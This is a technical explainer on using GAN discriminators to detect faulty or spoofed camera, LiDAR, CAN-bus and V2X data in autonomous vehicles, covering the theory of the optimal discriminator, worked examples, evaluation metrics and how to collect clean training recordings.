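# Using a GAN discriminator to detect adversarial or faulty sensor data in autonomous vehicles

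## What a GAN is and how a vehicle's sensor data goes wrong

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network, the generator, turns random noise into fake data, such as a picture of a street. The other, the discriminator, receives real and fake data and learns to score them differently. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method as a way to produce realistic data, which the generator does. Some researchers in vehicle safety and security instead train a GAN on recordings of ordinary driving, discard the generator and run the discriminator on live data. An unusual score may mean that a sensor has failed or that somebody is tampering with it.

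Autonomous vehicles need a check of this kind because their software works in stages. Perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects, planning software picks a path among them, and control software steers and brakes. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, that each stage relies on the correctness of the stage before it. A wrong sensor measurement can therefore make the vehicle steer wrongly.

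### The training game

Let x be a piece of real data and z a string of random numbers. The generator G turns z into a fake, G(z). The discriminator D takes either one and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the input is real. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the training objective as

$$\min_G \max_D V, \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log D(x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

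E is an average, over real data in the left-hand term and over random noise in the right-hand term. The goal is to adjust the discriminator to make V as large as possible, and the generator to make that largest value as small as possible. V is large when real data scores near 1 and fakes score near 0. If D gives 0.9 to every real item and 0.1 to every fake, V is about −0.21 (using natural logarithms). If D gives 0.5 to everything, which is no better than guessing, V falls to about −1.39.

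In practice, training alternates between the two networks. The training program draws a batch of real data and a batch of fakes and adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly to raise V. It then draws fresh noise and adjusts the generator's weights slightly to lower V. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step for each generator step. They also trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising the right-hand term of V. Early fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, which makes that term nearly flat and leaves the generator almost nothing to learn from. The replacement has the same end point and gives a much stronger signal early in training.

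Their paper also contains a result that matters a good deal for anyone who wants to reuse the discriminator. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where p_data(x) is how common x is among real data and p_g(x) is how common it is among the generator's fakes. If the generator becomes perfect, the two are equal and the output is one half everywhere. Faults and attacks appear nowhere in the formula. The discriminator learns to separate real data from one particular generator's fakes, and whether its score also moves on a dirty lens or a forged message depends on where those fakes happened to lie.

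*Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy* (Patel, Saridena and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor built for a small ground vehicle that steers by camera. The discriminator takes the camera image and a steering command and outputs a number that is low when the command suits the image. The monitor tries a range of commands, finds the one with the lowest output, and raises an alarm if the controller's actual command is too far from it. Patel and colleagues trained a generator alongside the discriminator to supply contrasting examples, but used "only the discriminator" on the vehicle.

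Most later detectors are simpler. They reverse the sign of the discriminator's output, so that a higher number means the data is more likely to be abnormal, and raise an alarm when this anomaly score passes a fixed threshold.

### Faults and attacks

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) also count fog and mud as faults, since they corrupt a sensor's output even though the sensor works as built. This wider definition is more practical for a detector because in either case the data is wrong or missing, and no attacker caused it.

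Attackers have two main techniques. Spoofing means sending a sensor or network false signals that pass as genuine. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model give a wrong output. A perturbation and a fault can look almost the same in the data but have very different effects. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) remark in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* that one dead pixel may not change a model's output, while one deliberately modified pixel may.

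A camera delivers a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value. Ceccarelli and Secci examined the parts of a vehicle camera, from the lens to the image processor, and worked out how each failure changes the picture. Dirt on the lens is one of the most common failures. Mud, dust and road debris build up and gradually hide part of the view. The dataset *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) simulates this by projecting patches of dirt onto recorded street images. Dirt on the outside of the lens wipes off, but a specialist may have to remove dirt inside it.

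An attacker can target the camera by putting a sticker on a traffic sign, with a pattern computed to stop the recognition software from detecting the sign. This is harder against a commercial system than against a recognition model alone. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. The sticker therefore has to work at every moment of the approach when the system could otherwise detect the sign.

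**LiDAR point clouds.** A LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and times their return. Its output, a point cloud, lists the three-dimensional coordinates where pulses hit a surface. As the laser ages it loses power, and distant objects drop out of the cloud. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues produced a similar gap on purpose by firing lasers from the roadside at a car's LiDAR to overwrite the genuine returns. Against a car driving at 60 km/h, the attack made an object vanish at least 96% of the time, down to a braking distance of 20 metres. In another test, a car controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware failed to detect an SUV-sized object ahead of it.

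Attackers can also add an object that isn't there, though this is harder in practice. In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) judge that faking a vehicle less than five metres away remains difficult against modern sensors. They consider a fake moving vehicle at middle distance more feasible, because the software that predicts other vehicles' paths may calculate that it will collide with the car and make the car brake hard. They also warn that fooling a sensor doesn't necessarily cause a crash, because the error must first survive comparison with the other sensors.

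The small computers, or control units, that run a vehicle's engine, brakes and gauges exchange messages over a shared network called the controller area network, or CAN bus. Each message carries up to eight bytes of content and an identifier that also sets its priority. Every unit on the bus receives every message, and the protocol cannot verify who sent it. A failing wheel-speed sensor is a typical fault. The control unit reads the wrong speed and broadcasts it on schedule in a correctly formatted message.

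Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *In-vehicle network intrusion detection systems*, describe a range of CAN attacks. In the crudest, an attacker floods the bus with top-priority messages so that nothing else gets through, which a message count would reveal. A masquerade attack is much harder to detect. The attacker first stops a genuine message from being sent, then sends false ones in its place with the same format and interval and with plausible values. The amount of traffic doesn't change, so a detector has to examine the content.

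**V2X messages.** Vehicles with V2X radios also broadcast their position, speed and heading to others nearby, so that a driver or an automated system can learn of a car braking beyond the next bend. Any error in the sender's measurements carries over into the broadcast. Between tall buildings, for example, satellite signals bounce off walls, and a car may report a position one lane away from its true one. An attacker with a working transmitter can also report a stationary car where the motorway is empty, and approaching vehicles may brake for it. A digital signature on the message verifies the sender's credentials, but not that the reported position is true.

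### Why learn only from normal data

Training a network to tell attacks from normal data, meaning data from a vehicle that is neither under attack nor faulty, is the obvious way to build a detector, but it requires labelled examples of attacks, which are hard to get. Sabuhi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reviewed 128 papers in *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection* and found that a shortage of abnormal data motivated much of the work, because abnormal behaviour is costly or dangerous to the system that produces it. Recording LiDAR attacks on a public road, for example, would mean repeatedly blinding the sensor in traffic. Someone must then go through the recordings and mark where each attack begins and ends.

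The variety of faults and attacks is also a problem. Possenti and colleagues wrote 94 routines to imitate faults in cameras, LiDARs and radars alone, and Khan and colleagues counted 20 distinct methods of attacking perception. A supervised detector tends to recognize little beyond its training examples, so it is a poor defense against new attacks. In *GIDS*, Seo, Song and Kim (2019) trained the discriminator of a CAN attack detector on one type of attack at a time and tested it on four. After training on flood attacks, it caught 99.9% of floods and none of the other three types. After training on messages with random identifiers and contents, it caught 98.7% of those, a third of the attacks on the engine-speed reading, and about 2% of each of the other two types.

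Normal data has none of these drawbacks. Any fleet produces it by driving, and the only label it needs is confirmation that nothing was wrong at the time. Sabuhi and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to train a GAN on normal data, score new data, and classify it as abnormal if the score is beyond a threshold. In principle, the detector can then flag an unseen attack, meaning a type with no examples in the data used to train the detector, choose the model or set the threshold.

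This kind of detector responds to unfamiliar data, so it can flag a first snowfall as well as a fault or an attack. A single score also can't distinguish a fault, such as a blocked lens, from an attack, such as a sticker.

### Measuring a detector

Detectors for vehicle data usually score it in windows of a fixed number of consecutive messages or measurements. Suppose a test has 10,000 windows, and 100 of them contain an attack. The table gives invented results for one detector at three thresholds.

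| Threshold | Attack windows flagged | Attack windows missed | Normal windows flagged | Normal windows passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 99 | 9,801 |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 198 | 9,702 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 1,980 | 7,920 |

The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of abnormal windows that the detector flags. At the middle threshold it is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of normal windows that it flags, which is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. The detector raised 278 alarms and 80 were correct, so precision is 29%.

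Precision depends on the share of attacks in the test data as well as on the detector. If the same detector, at the same threshold, is tested on 5,000 attack windows and 5,000 normal ones, it flags 4,000 of the attacks and 100 of the normal windows, and its precision rises to 98%. Papers often test on data with a large share of attacks, so their precision figures do not apply to a road where attacks are rare.

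*Accuracy*, the share of all windows that the detector classifies correctly, is even more misleading. The detector's accuracy is 97.8% at the middle threshold. A system that never raises an alarm would miss every abnormal window, yet its accuracy would be 99% because it classifies all 9,900 normal windows correctly. That is higher than the detector's accuracy at every threshold in the table.

Sabuhi and colleagues found that 53% of the studies in their review used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or *AUROC*, which does not depend on any one threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the probability that a random abnormal window scores as more abnormal than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Connecting the three points from the table and the two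 corners, where the detector flags nothing or everything, with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.95.

AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but a high score alone is not reassuring. About four fifths of that 0.95 comes from the part of the curve where the detector flags more than 20% of normal windows, a false alarm rate drivers would not tolerate.

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017) presented AnoGAN in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*. It was, to their knowledge, the first use of a GAN to find abnormal data. They trained it on scans of healthy retinas and tested it on scans with signs of disease. Their full score, which also used the generator to search for the closest healthy-looking image, reached an AUROC of 0.89. The discriminator's output alone reached 0.72 and caught only 51% of the abnormal images at its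 best cut-off. Vehicle researchers took up the idea in 2018, when Seo and colleagues presented GIDS at a security conference and Patel and colleagues published their steering monitor.

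## When the discriminator's score separates abnormal data from normal data

AnoGAN's discriminator, used alone, was better than chance but too weak to serve as an alarm in a car. A discriminator's performance depends mainly on where the generator places its fake samples.

### Deriving the best discriminator

Hold the generator fixed and ask which discriminator makes the training objective V as large as possible. The averages in V are sums over all possible inputs, each weighted by how common it is, so V is an integral:

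$$V = \int \big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]\,dx$$

Suppose the discriminator can take a separate value at each x. The integral is then largest when the bracket is largest at each point. Let a = p_data(x) and b = p_g(x). The derivative of a log D + b log(1 − D) with respect to D is a/D − b/(1 − D), which is zero when D = a/(a + b). The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. It is the formula for D* in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper.

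If the generator is perfect, the density of normal data, a, equals the density of fakes, b, so D* is 1/2. Where the generator makes fakes but normal data never occurs, a is zero and D* is 0, which is what a detector needs. Where both densities are zero, the bracket is zero for every value of D, so training does not set the output, which depends on whatever weights the network ends up with. A broken wheel-speed sensor that reports 400 km/h would produce such an input if neither the recordings nor the fakes ever came near that speed.

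### A worked example

Let normal data be a single number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the generator produce a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation s. The formula becomes

$$D^*(x) = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{s}\exp\!\left[\frac{x^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{s^2}\right)\right]}$$

| Generator's standard deviation | D* at x = 0 | D* at x = 3 | D* at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
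| 1.5 (too wide) | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.00007 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (too narrow) | 0.41 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The wide generator produces a good detector because its fakes outnumber real data in the tails, so the discriminator's output falls steadily with distance from zero. An outlier at 3 scores as more abnormal than 99.7% of normal data, for an AUROC of 0.997. With the narrow generator, the order reverses and the AUROC for the same outlier is 0.003, so a detector that flags low outputs would flag the most ordinary data first. With the perfect generator, the detector does no better than chance.

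Inspecting the fakes would not reveal the problem. Every fake from the narrow generator looks plausible, more so than those from the wide one.

A generator can also have the right standard deviation but the wrong mean. If its mean is 1 instead of 0, D* is 0.08 at x = 3 and 0.97 at x = −3, so the discriminator detects outliers only on the side where the generated data lies.

GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a small part of the variety in the data. In *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018) trained an ordinary GAN on 100,000 points in seven clusters around a circle, and the generator ended up producing only one cluster. If it copied that cluster exactly, the formula gives D* = 1/8 there and 1 in the other six. Similarly, if a vehicle's generator had learned only motorway driving, the discriminator would give normal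 motorway data low scores, making it look anomalous.

### The Wasserstein critic

Many detectors use a different kind of discriminator, the critic of a Wasserstein GAN. A critic outputs any real number instead of a probability. Training raises its average output on real data minus its average output on fakes:

$$\max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

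The critic f must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning its outputs for two inputs can differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. Under that limit, the largest possible gap between the critic's average scores on real and fake data equals the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the fakes must be moved to match the distribution of the real data.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, illustrates the critic's advantage over an ordinary discriminator with an example in which all the real data is at 0 and all the fakes are at some positive number t. The best ordinary discriminator outputs 1 at 0 and 0 at t, however small t is, so the objective has the same value whether the fakes are close to the real data or far from it. The critic f(x) = −x scores the two points 0 and −t, so the gap grows with the error and the generator always has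 something to learn from.

The exact limit on the slope is hard to enforce in a neural network. Haloui and colleagues describe two approximations. Weight clipping keeps every weight in a narrow range, such as −0.01 to 0.01. A gradient penalty increases the training loss whenever the critic's slope differs from 1 at points on a straight line between a real item and a fake. Far from both kinds of data, no penalty applies, so the slope can take any value.

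Like an ordinary discriminator, a critic can score outliers either above or below typical data, depending on the generator. In the bell-curve example, the best critic is −|x| for the wide generator and +|x| for the narrow one. The most typical value scores 0 in both cases, but an outlier at 3 scores −3 with the wide generator and +3 with the narrow one. With a perfect generator, every critic has an objective value of zero, so training does not select among them.

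### The dispute over discriminators as detectors

Haloui and colleagues, who worked with aircraft sensor data at Airbus, concluded that a discriminator can detect only anomalies that resemble what the generator produced during training. If the generator learns to reproduce the training data exactly, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input and detects nothing. They quote one of the inventors of GANs, who made the same point and wrote that the discriminator is "not a generalized detector of weird things."

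A Wasserstein GAN trained on the seven clusters did not collapse, though it scattered some fakes between the clusters. Its critic looked useful because the researchers could treat any point as abnormal if the critic's output fell outside the range seen on the training data. They then trained a second Wasserstein GAN on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 9 and tested whether its critic could pick out zeros. It failed, and they suspected the cause was the number of dimensions, which is 2 for a point in the plane and 784 for a digit image. A score based on how badly the generator could rebuild each image worked far better on the same task, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 97%.

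Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, dispute the theoretical part of this case. The result that the discriminator ends up scoring everything 1/2 assumes that training compares the generator with the full distribution of normal data. Real training uses a finite set of recorded items, which a generator with continuous output can never match exactly, so the discriminator always has some difference to learn.

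They proved a theorem for a critic. Let x₁ to x_N be the training items. Assume that the 1-Lipschitz condition is the only limit on the critic, and that the generator has a continuous distribution with positive density throughout some region S. The best critic then has the form

$$D^*(x) = \max_i\,\big[D^*(x_i) - \lVert x - x_i\rVert\big] \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } S$$

Training lowers the critic's score on fakes as far as the slope limit allows. Under that limit, a fake's score can't drop below any training item's score minus the distance to that item. Suppose the training items are 0 and 1, and the generator spreads its fakes evenly from −1 to 2. By symmetry, the best critic gives both training items the same score, say 0. Each fake's score is then the negative of its distance to the nearest training item, which is −0.5 at the midpoint between the two items and −1 at the point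 2.

That is a good anomaly score, but the theorem does not cover inputs outside S, where Han and colleagues state that the critic's values do not affect the objective. In the example, only the slope limit constrains the critic at the point 5, and it allows any output from −4 to 2, so an outlier there could score as more normal than the training data. The theorem therefore gives no reason to disagree with Haloui and colleagues about such inputs.

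The formula also does not place every outlier inside S below the normal data, because it relates an item's score to those of nearby training items, which may differ widely. In the bell-curve example with the narrow generator, the critic's score rises roughly as |x| up to the most extreme training item and falls beyond it. If that item lies at 3.2, an outlier at 6 scores about 0.4, which is higher than the scores of roughly 30% of normal data.

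The proof also doesn't specify which measure of distance a trained discriminator uses, and Han and colleagues concede that this is hard to find out. Whatever the measure, the slope limit caps how much a small change to an input can change the score. Adversarial perturbations are small by design, so they can barely change the score of a discriminator that obeys the limit, unless its measure of distance happens to magnify that particular change.

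They proved the result only for Wasserstein critics, but expect a similar principle to hold for other GANs. Their detection experiments don't test the result directly, because their anomaly score combines the error in rebuilding an item with differences in the discriminator's internal activations, and never uses the discriminator's raw output.

Other experiments did use the output of an unmodified GAN's discriminator, which performed poorly on images. In *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wang, Zhang and Liu (2018) tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They treated one class at a time as normal and the other nine as abnormal, and the average AUROC was 0.647. On four tables of numerical records, such as network connections and measurements from a space shuttle, the same kind of discriminator scored between 0.79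 and 0.99. This fits the suspicion about dimensions and is mildly encouraging for CAN and V2X data, which have far fewer values per item than a camera image.

The discriminator's internal activations may hold more information than its output. In *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection*, Zenati, Romain and colleagues (2018) trained a discriminator to tell a pair of identical images from an image paired with its reconstruction. On CIFAR-10, the discriminator's output reached an AUROC of 0.540, and a score from its last internal layer reached 0.607. On photographs of house numbers, the AUROCs were 0.504 and 0.575. Their explanation is again that a successful GAN leaves the output uninformative. The gain was modest, though, and plain pixel-by-pixel error did about as well as the activations on both datasets.

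*GradPCA* (2025) contains a "no free lunch" theorem about detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. For any such detector and any fixed normal data, there is some kind of abnormal data on which the detector does no better than random guessing. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that perfect detection is impossible in general if normal and abnormal data overlap, but that a learner can succeed if a fixed minimum distance separates them.

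Abnormal data in vehicles can lie far from normal data or closely resemble it. A fully blocked lens gives images far from any normal street scene, while a masquerade attack that sends plausible speeds gives messages that could each be genuine. No score on single messages can reliably separate these messages from genuine ones, so a detector has to look at longer windows or compare several signals, where the false values may be inconsistent with the other data.

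### Changing what the discriminator trains against

A detector therefore needs some assumption about where abnormal data lies. In an ordinary GAN, this assumption comes from the generator, though not by design. Several researchers have changed the training objective to set the assumption deliberately, which adds terms to the denominator of D* or changes p_g.

Wang and colleagues' minimum-likelihood GAN adds a term that rewards the generator for giving low probability to normal data. The formula for D* stays the same, but p_g no longer converges to p_data, so the discriminator's output does not settle at 1/2. Because a GAN's density can't be computed directly, they trained another network to find, for each real item, noise from which the generator makes something similar, and then pushed the generator away from that item. On toy data, many of the GAN's fakes lay just outside the normal region,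 which is where a detector needs them.

The reward does not guarantee a wide generator. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the generator's distribution accounts for real data. In the bell-curve example, it is 0.13 for the wide generator and 0.16 for the narrow one, so the useless narrow generator gets a slightly higher reward. The rest of the objective, which matches average features of real and fake data, has to keep the generator's distribution from narrowing.

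On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose only from 0.647 to 0.657, and the method did worse than the ordinary GAN on three of the ten classes. Wang and colleagues used a small holdout set to decide when to stop training, and recorded the best AUROC on it. That set must have contained abnormal images, because AUROC cannot be computed without them.

**Adding a penalty distribution.** Yang, Soltani Bozchalooi and Darve (2020), in *Regularized Cycle Consistent Generative Adversarial Network for Anomaly Detection*, mixed random noise into the training and labelled it fake. If t(x) is the density of the noise, the best discriminator becomes

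$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)+t(x)}$$

Noise with a wide spread covers regions that the generator never reaches, so D* is now near 0 there. In the bell-curve example with the narrow generator, adding noise with standard deviation 3 lowers D* at x = 3 from 0.99 to 0.05, so the outlier now looks abnormal. At x = 0, D* only falls from 0.41 to 0.36.

Yang and colleagues tested the method with and without the noise on medical records of thyroid patients, 2.5% of whom were abnormal. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, rose from 64.9% to 75.8%. On heart-rhythm records it rose from 50.9% to 54.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The anomaly score came from a second discriminator that compares each record with its rebuilt copy, so the experiment shows that the noise improved training as a whole but gives less evidence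 about the output of the discriminator in the formula.

They also say the method should fail when there is a very large amount of training data and the anomalies are far from it, because the noise then mainly lowers the score of rare but normal items. Fleets record a lot of data, and hard braking is rare but normal, so the method could raise false alarms during hard braking, when they could be especially harmful.

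Random noise is also a poor stand-in for faulty camera images, because no fault turns a picture of a street into static. *ALGAN* (Murase and Fukumizu, 2022) uses the generator to produce the abnormal examples. It feeds the generator random numbers with four times the usual standard deviation, which gives slightly degraded pictures, and stores pictures generated earlier in training. The discriminator learns to reject both, along with the ordinary fakes. In the paper's settings, current ordinary fakes made up 56% of the fake side of the discriminator's training. If the generator becomes perfect and the other pictures don't overlap with the normal data, D* is 0.64 on normal data and falls towards 0 where only the degraded pictures lie.

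The anomaly score is the discriminator's raw output, so this is the most direct test of a discriminator as a detector. On MVTec-AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of industrial products and materials with and without defects, the average AUROC was 0.643 without the additional stored and degraded pictures. Adding only the stored pictures raised it to 0.761, adding only the degraded ones raised it to 0.779, and adding both raised it to 0.878. Scoring took 10.6 milliseconds per image because only one network has to run.

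Murase and Fukumizu kept the saved version of the network that did best on validation images with real defects, so those defects influenced which version they tested. PatchCore, a detector that uses features from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, scored higher on the same dataset, at 0.991. The discriminator also lost to an older GAN method on screws and hazelnuts, which lie at a different angle in every picture. Murase and Fukumizu suggest that the large change from rotation hides the small change from a defect. This could be a bigger problem for street images, which vary far more than pictures of screws.

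**Adding known anomalies.** An engineer who has a few real examples can put them on the fake side. Tian, Su and Yin (2022), in *Anomaly Detection by Leveraging Incomplete Anomalous Knowledge with Anomaly-Aware Bidirectional GANs*, did this, and the density of the known anomalies, p₋, joins the denominator:

$$D^* = \frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_{\text{data}}+p_{-}+p_g}$$

The optimal discriminator's score, D*, falls to 0 on the known anomalies and is unchanged wherever their density, p₋, is zero. On CIFAR-10, with one class treated as normal and the other nine as abnormal, the average AUROC was 65.0% without abnormal examples in training. It rose to 80.2% when Tian and colleagues added examples from just one abnormal class, equal in number to 1% of the normal images. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images reached 55.6%.

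The improvement on the other eight classes must come from the generator, because the formula doesn't affect them. Tian and colleagues scored images by reconstruction error or by the size of their latent code, and used the discriminator only in training. They also tuned settings on a fifth of the test images, which included all nine abnormal classes. OpenGAN, a detector for images, uses real outliers to choose which discriminator checkpoint to keep.

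GAN training varies from run to run, so a single discriminator may perform unusually well or badly. Wang and colleagues trained several discriminators separately and averaged their outputs. Averaging does not change any individual D*. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average AUROC of the minimum-likelihood GAN from 0.657 to 0.679, and to 0.687 when they first rescaled the outputs so that no single network dominated. The benefit levelled off at about five networks with rescaling and ten without.

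Han and colleagues trained three generators and three discriminators together, pairing them at random at each step, so every discriminator was trained on fakes from every generator. In an ordinary GAN, p_g in each discriminator's formula then becomes the average density of the three generators. For critics, the region S in the theorem grows to cover everything the three generators produce.

Training one discriminator against several generators can work where averaging separately trained discriminators fails. In the bell-curve example, two discriminators trained separately, one on the wide generator and one on the narrow, give the outlier at 3 an average output of 1.12 before conversion to a probability, and give the most typical value 0.02. The average ranks the outlier as more normal because the discriminator that is wrong about it has a much more extreme output than the one that is right.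 A single discriminator trained against both generators ranks the two values correctly, giving a probability of 0.20 for the outlier and 0.49 for the typical value.

Han and colleagues tested the ensemble method on f-AnoGAN, a faster successor of AnoGAN that uses a Wasserstein critic. They treated one CIFAR-10 class at a time as abnormal and the other nine as normal. Wang and Tian did the reverse, so their figures are not comparable with Han's. The ensemble raised the average AUROC from 0.611 to 0.685 and improved it on all ten classes, but running time roughly tripled. In a single GAN, the discriminator's internal activations differed between training images and new normal images, a sign that it had memorised the training images. In the ensemble, the activations for the two sets were very similar. VehiGAN, a detector for false V2X messages, also uses an ensemble of critics.

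## Collecting the real data that the discriminator learns from

A discriminator learns what normal sensor data looks like only from its training recordings. In the formula for D*, p_data comes from the recordings and p_g from the generator. If the recordings include no snowy roads, improving the generator can't make a snowy road look normal to the discriminator.

### Gaps and contamination

If a fleet records only in summer, the detector may raise a false alarm in snow on a car with working sensors, or its score may be arbitrary if the generator's fakes never covered snowy scenes. An unfamiliar road, driver, vehicle model or software version can have the same effect.

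Some published detectors were trained on very little driving data. Seo and colleagues trained GIDS on 1,171,637 messages from one Hyundai Sonata, which is about ten minutes of data at the 1,954 messages a second they give for the CAN bus. In *CANet*, Hanselmann, Dormann and colleagues (2019) used 13 hours of data from a test vehicle to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild normal data and flags whatever it rebuilds badly. They left out starting and switching off the engine, so the detector can't be relied on to avoid false alarms at those times.

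Contamination causes the opposite error, in which the detector misses an attack. In the bell-curve example with the wide generator, D* was 0.00007 for an outlier at 6. If 1% of the recording comes from an attack whose values cluster around 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, D* at 6 rises to 0.99, higher than the 0.60 for the most typical normal value. If the generator also learned to copy the attack, D* at 6 would be near one half, as it is for normal data, and the detector would still miss the attack.

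Berg, Ahlberg and Felsberg (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning of Anomaly Detection from Contaminated Image Data*, found that adding anomalies to the training images of several GAN-based detectors made detection worse. They recovered some of the lost performance by training an extra network alongside the generator and scoring images with it instead. *Leveraging Contaminated Datasets to Learn Clean-Data Distribution with Purified Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) keeps the discriminator's output as the score and corrects the training with a small set of collected anomalies, which helps only engineers who already have examples of the anomalies in their recordings.

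### A recording procedure

Data collection should start with a written list of the conditions in which the detector will run, covering weather, road types, speeds, drivers, vehicle variants and software versions. The list should include changes between states, such as starting the engine or pulling out of a parking space, because CAN traffic varies with what the vehicle is doing. In the recordings behind *ATHENA* (2025), a CAN attack detector, one message type arrived every 0.10 seconds, while the interval of another drifted over a longer period. A short recording would make the second type look more regular than it is.

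The team then records every condition on the list and logs the vehicle, route, date and software version with each trip. For V2X messages, *VEHIGAN* (Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues) suggests that the authority running the network choose trusted vehicles in advance and collect their messages. This keeps out dishonest senders, but the data can still contain accidental position errors.

The next step is to look for hidden faults and attacks in the recordings. *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024) lists three ways they get in: misconfigured equipment, an attack already under way during recording, and deliberate tampering with the training data. Fault codes, a workshop inspection before and after the trip, and comparisons between sensors can expose many faults. An engineer can also train a first detector and examine the windows with the most abnormal scores.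 Deleting all of these windows would be a mistake because some will contain rare but normal events, such as hard braking.

The stored files need access controls to prevent tampering. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) considers an attacker who never touches the running system but adds attack samples to the "normal" pool or alters selected measurements in it. The researchers kept their validation and test data clean, but acknowledge that this may be optimistic because the same breach could reach those data too.

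The data should be split by trip, never by window. If each window holds ten messages and starts one message after the previous one, adjacent windows share nine messages. After a random 70/30 split, 91% of the test windows have at least one adjacent window in the training set, so the test mostly measures memorization. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of industrial control data, found random splits to be a recurring weakness. Splitting by time is better but can still leak test information into training, for example when a window straddles the boundary or when the scaling is computed from the whole dataset.

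An automotive engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) made the same mistake by pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. The interviews also covered recordings made by driving through the same place in different directions, so it is safer to split camera data by location as well as by trip.

A detector trained on attack recordings can learn differences between recording sessions instead of signs of an attack. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) examines power-grid data in which each type of attack was recorded in a separate session. The two most influential inputs were the number of packets and their total length in each window, and both could reflect how busy the network was that day. Recording normal and attack traffic in the same session removes most of this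 doubt.

The real data used to train the discriminator should contain no attack or fault data. The excluded data should be divided by type, so that some types can help to choose the model and the rest are not used until the final test.

Finally, a team should plan to record new data whenever the vehicle changes. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a software update to the server side of a parking service. Before the update, processor load stayed between 0.22 and 0.52 of capacity. Afterwards it repeatedly dropped to zero and peaked near 1. The system recommended retraining only when three drift detectors, which compare recent data with older data, had all detected a change. This happened about ten minutes after the update.

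This was server load, not sensor data, but an update to a braking controller could change CAN traffic just as abruptly. The manufacturer knows the release date, so it can record data with the new software before the release instead of waiting for a drift alarm. Retraining automatically on recent data is riskier, because the discriminator would learn any attack under way at the time as normal.

### Auditing "trained on normal data only"

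The claim "trained on normal data only" can be true of a network's weights even if attack data influenced the architecture, the window size, the saved version of the network or the threshold. GIDS, VehiGAN and two other systems show how. Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, present an image detector with one version trained without outliers and one trained with them. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Adversarial Learning Framework for Controller Area Network Bus Intrusion Detection*, openly train on some attacks and test on a type they left out.

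| System | Training | Choosing the model | Setting the threshold | Where attacks or outliers entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIDS (Seo and colleagues) | First discriminator: normal data and known attacks. Second: normal data and fakes | Best detection among four network combinations; most accurate window size | 0.1, found by experiment | First discriminator's training; model choice; probably threshold |
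| VehiGAN (Shahriar and colleagues) | Simulated normal messages and fakes | Best average score on a validation set with attacks | High percentile of scores on normal training data | Model choice |
| OpenGAN (Kong and Ramanan) | Normal data and fakes; the full version adds real outliers | Best result on a validation set with real outliers | None for AUROC, the main measure | Model choice; training of the full version |
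| Semi-supervised GAN (Kim, Im and colleagues) | 5% of the data with labels, then 25% more, both with known attacks; fakes | Window size compared on the withheld attacks | 0.5, fixed in advance | Training; model choice |

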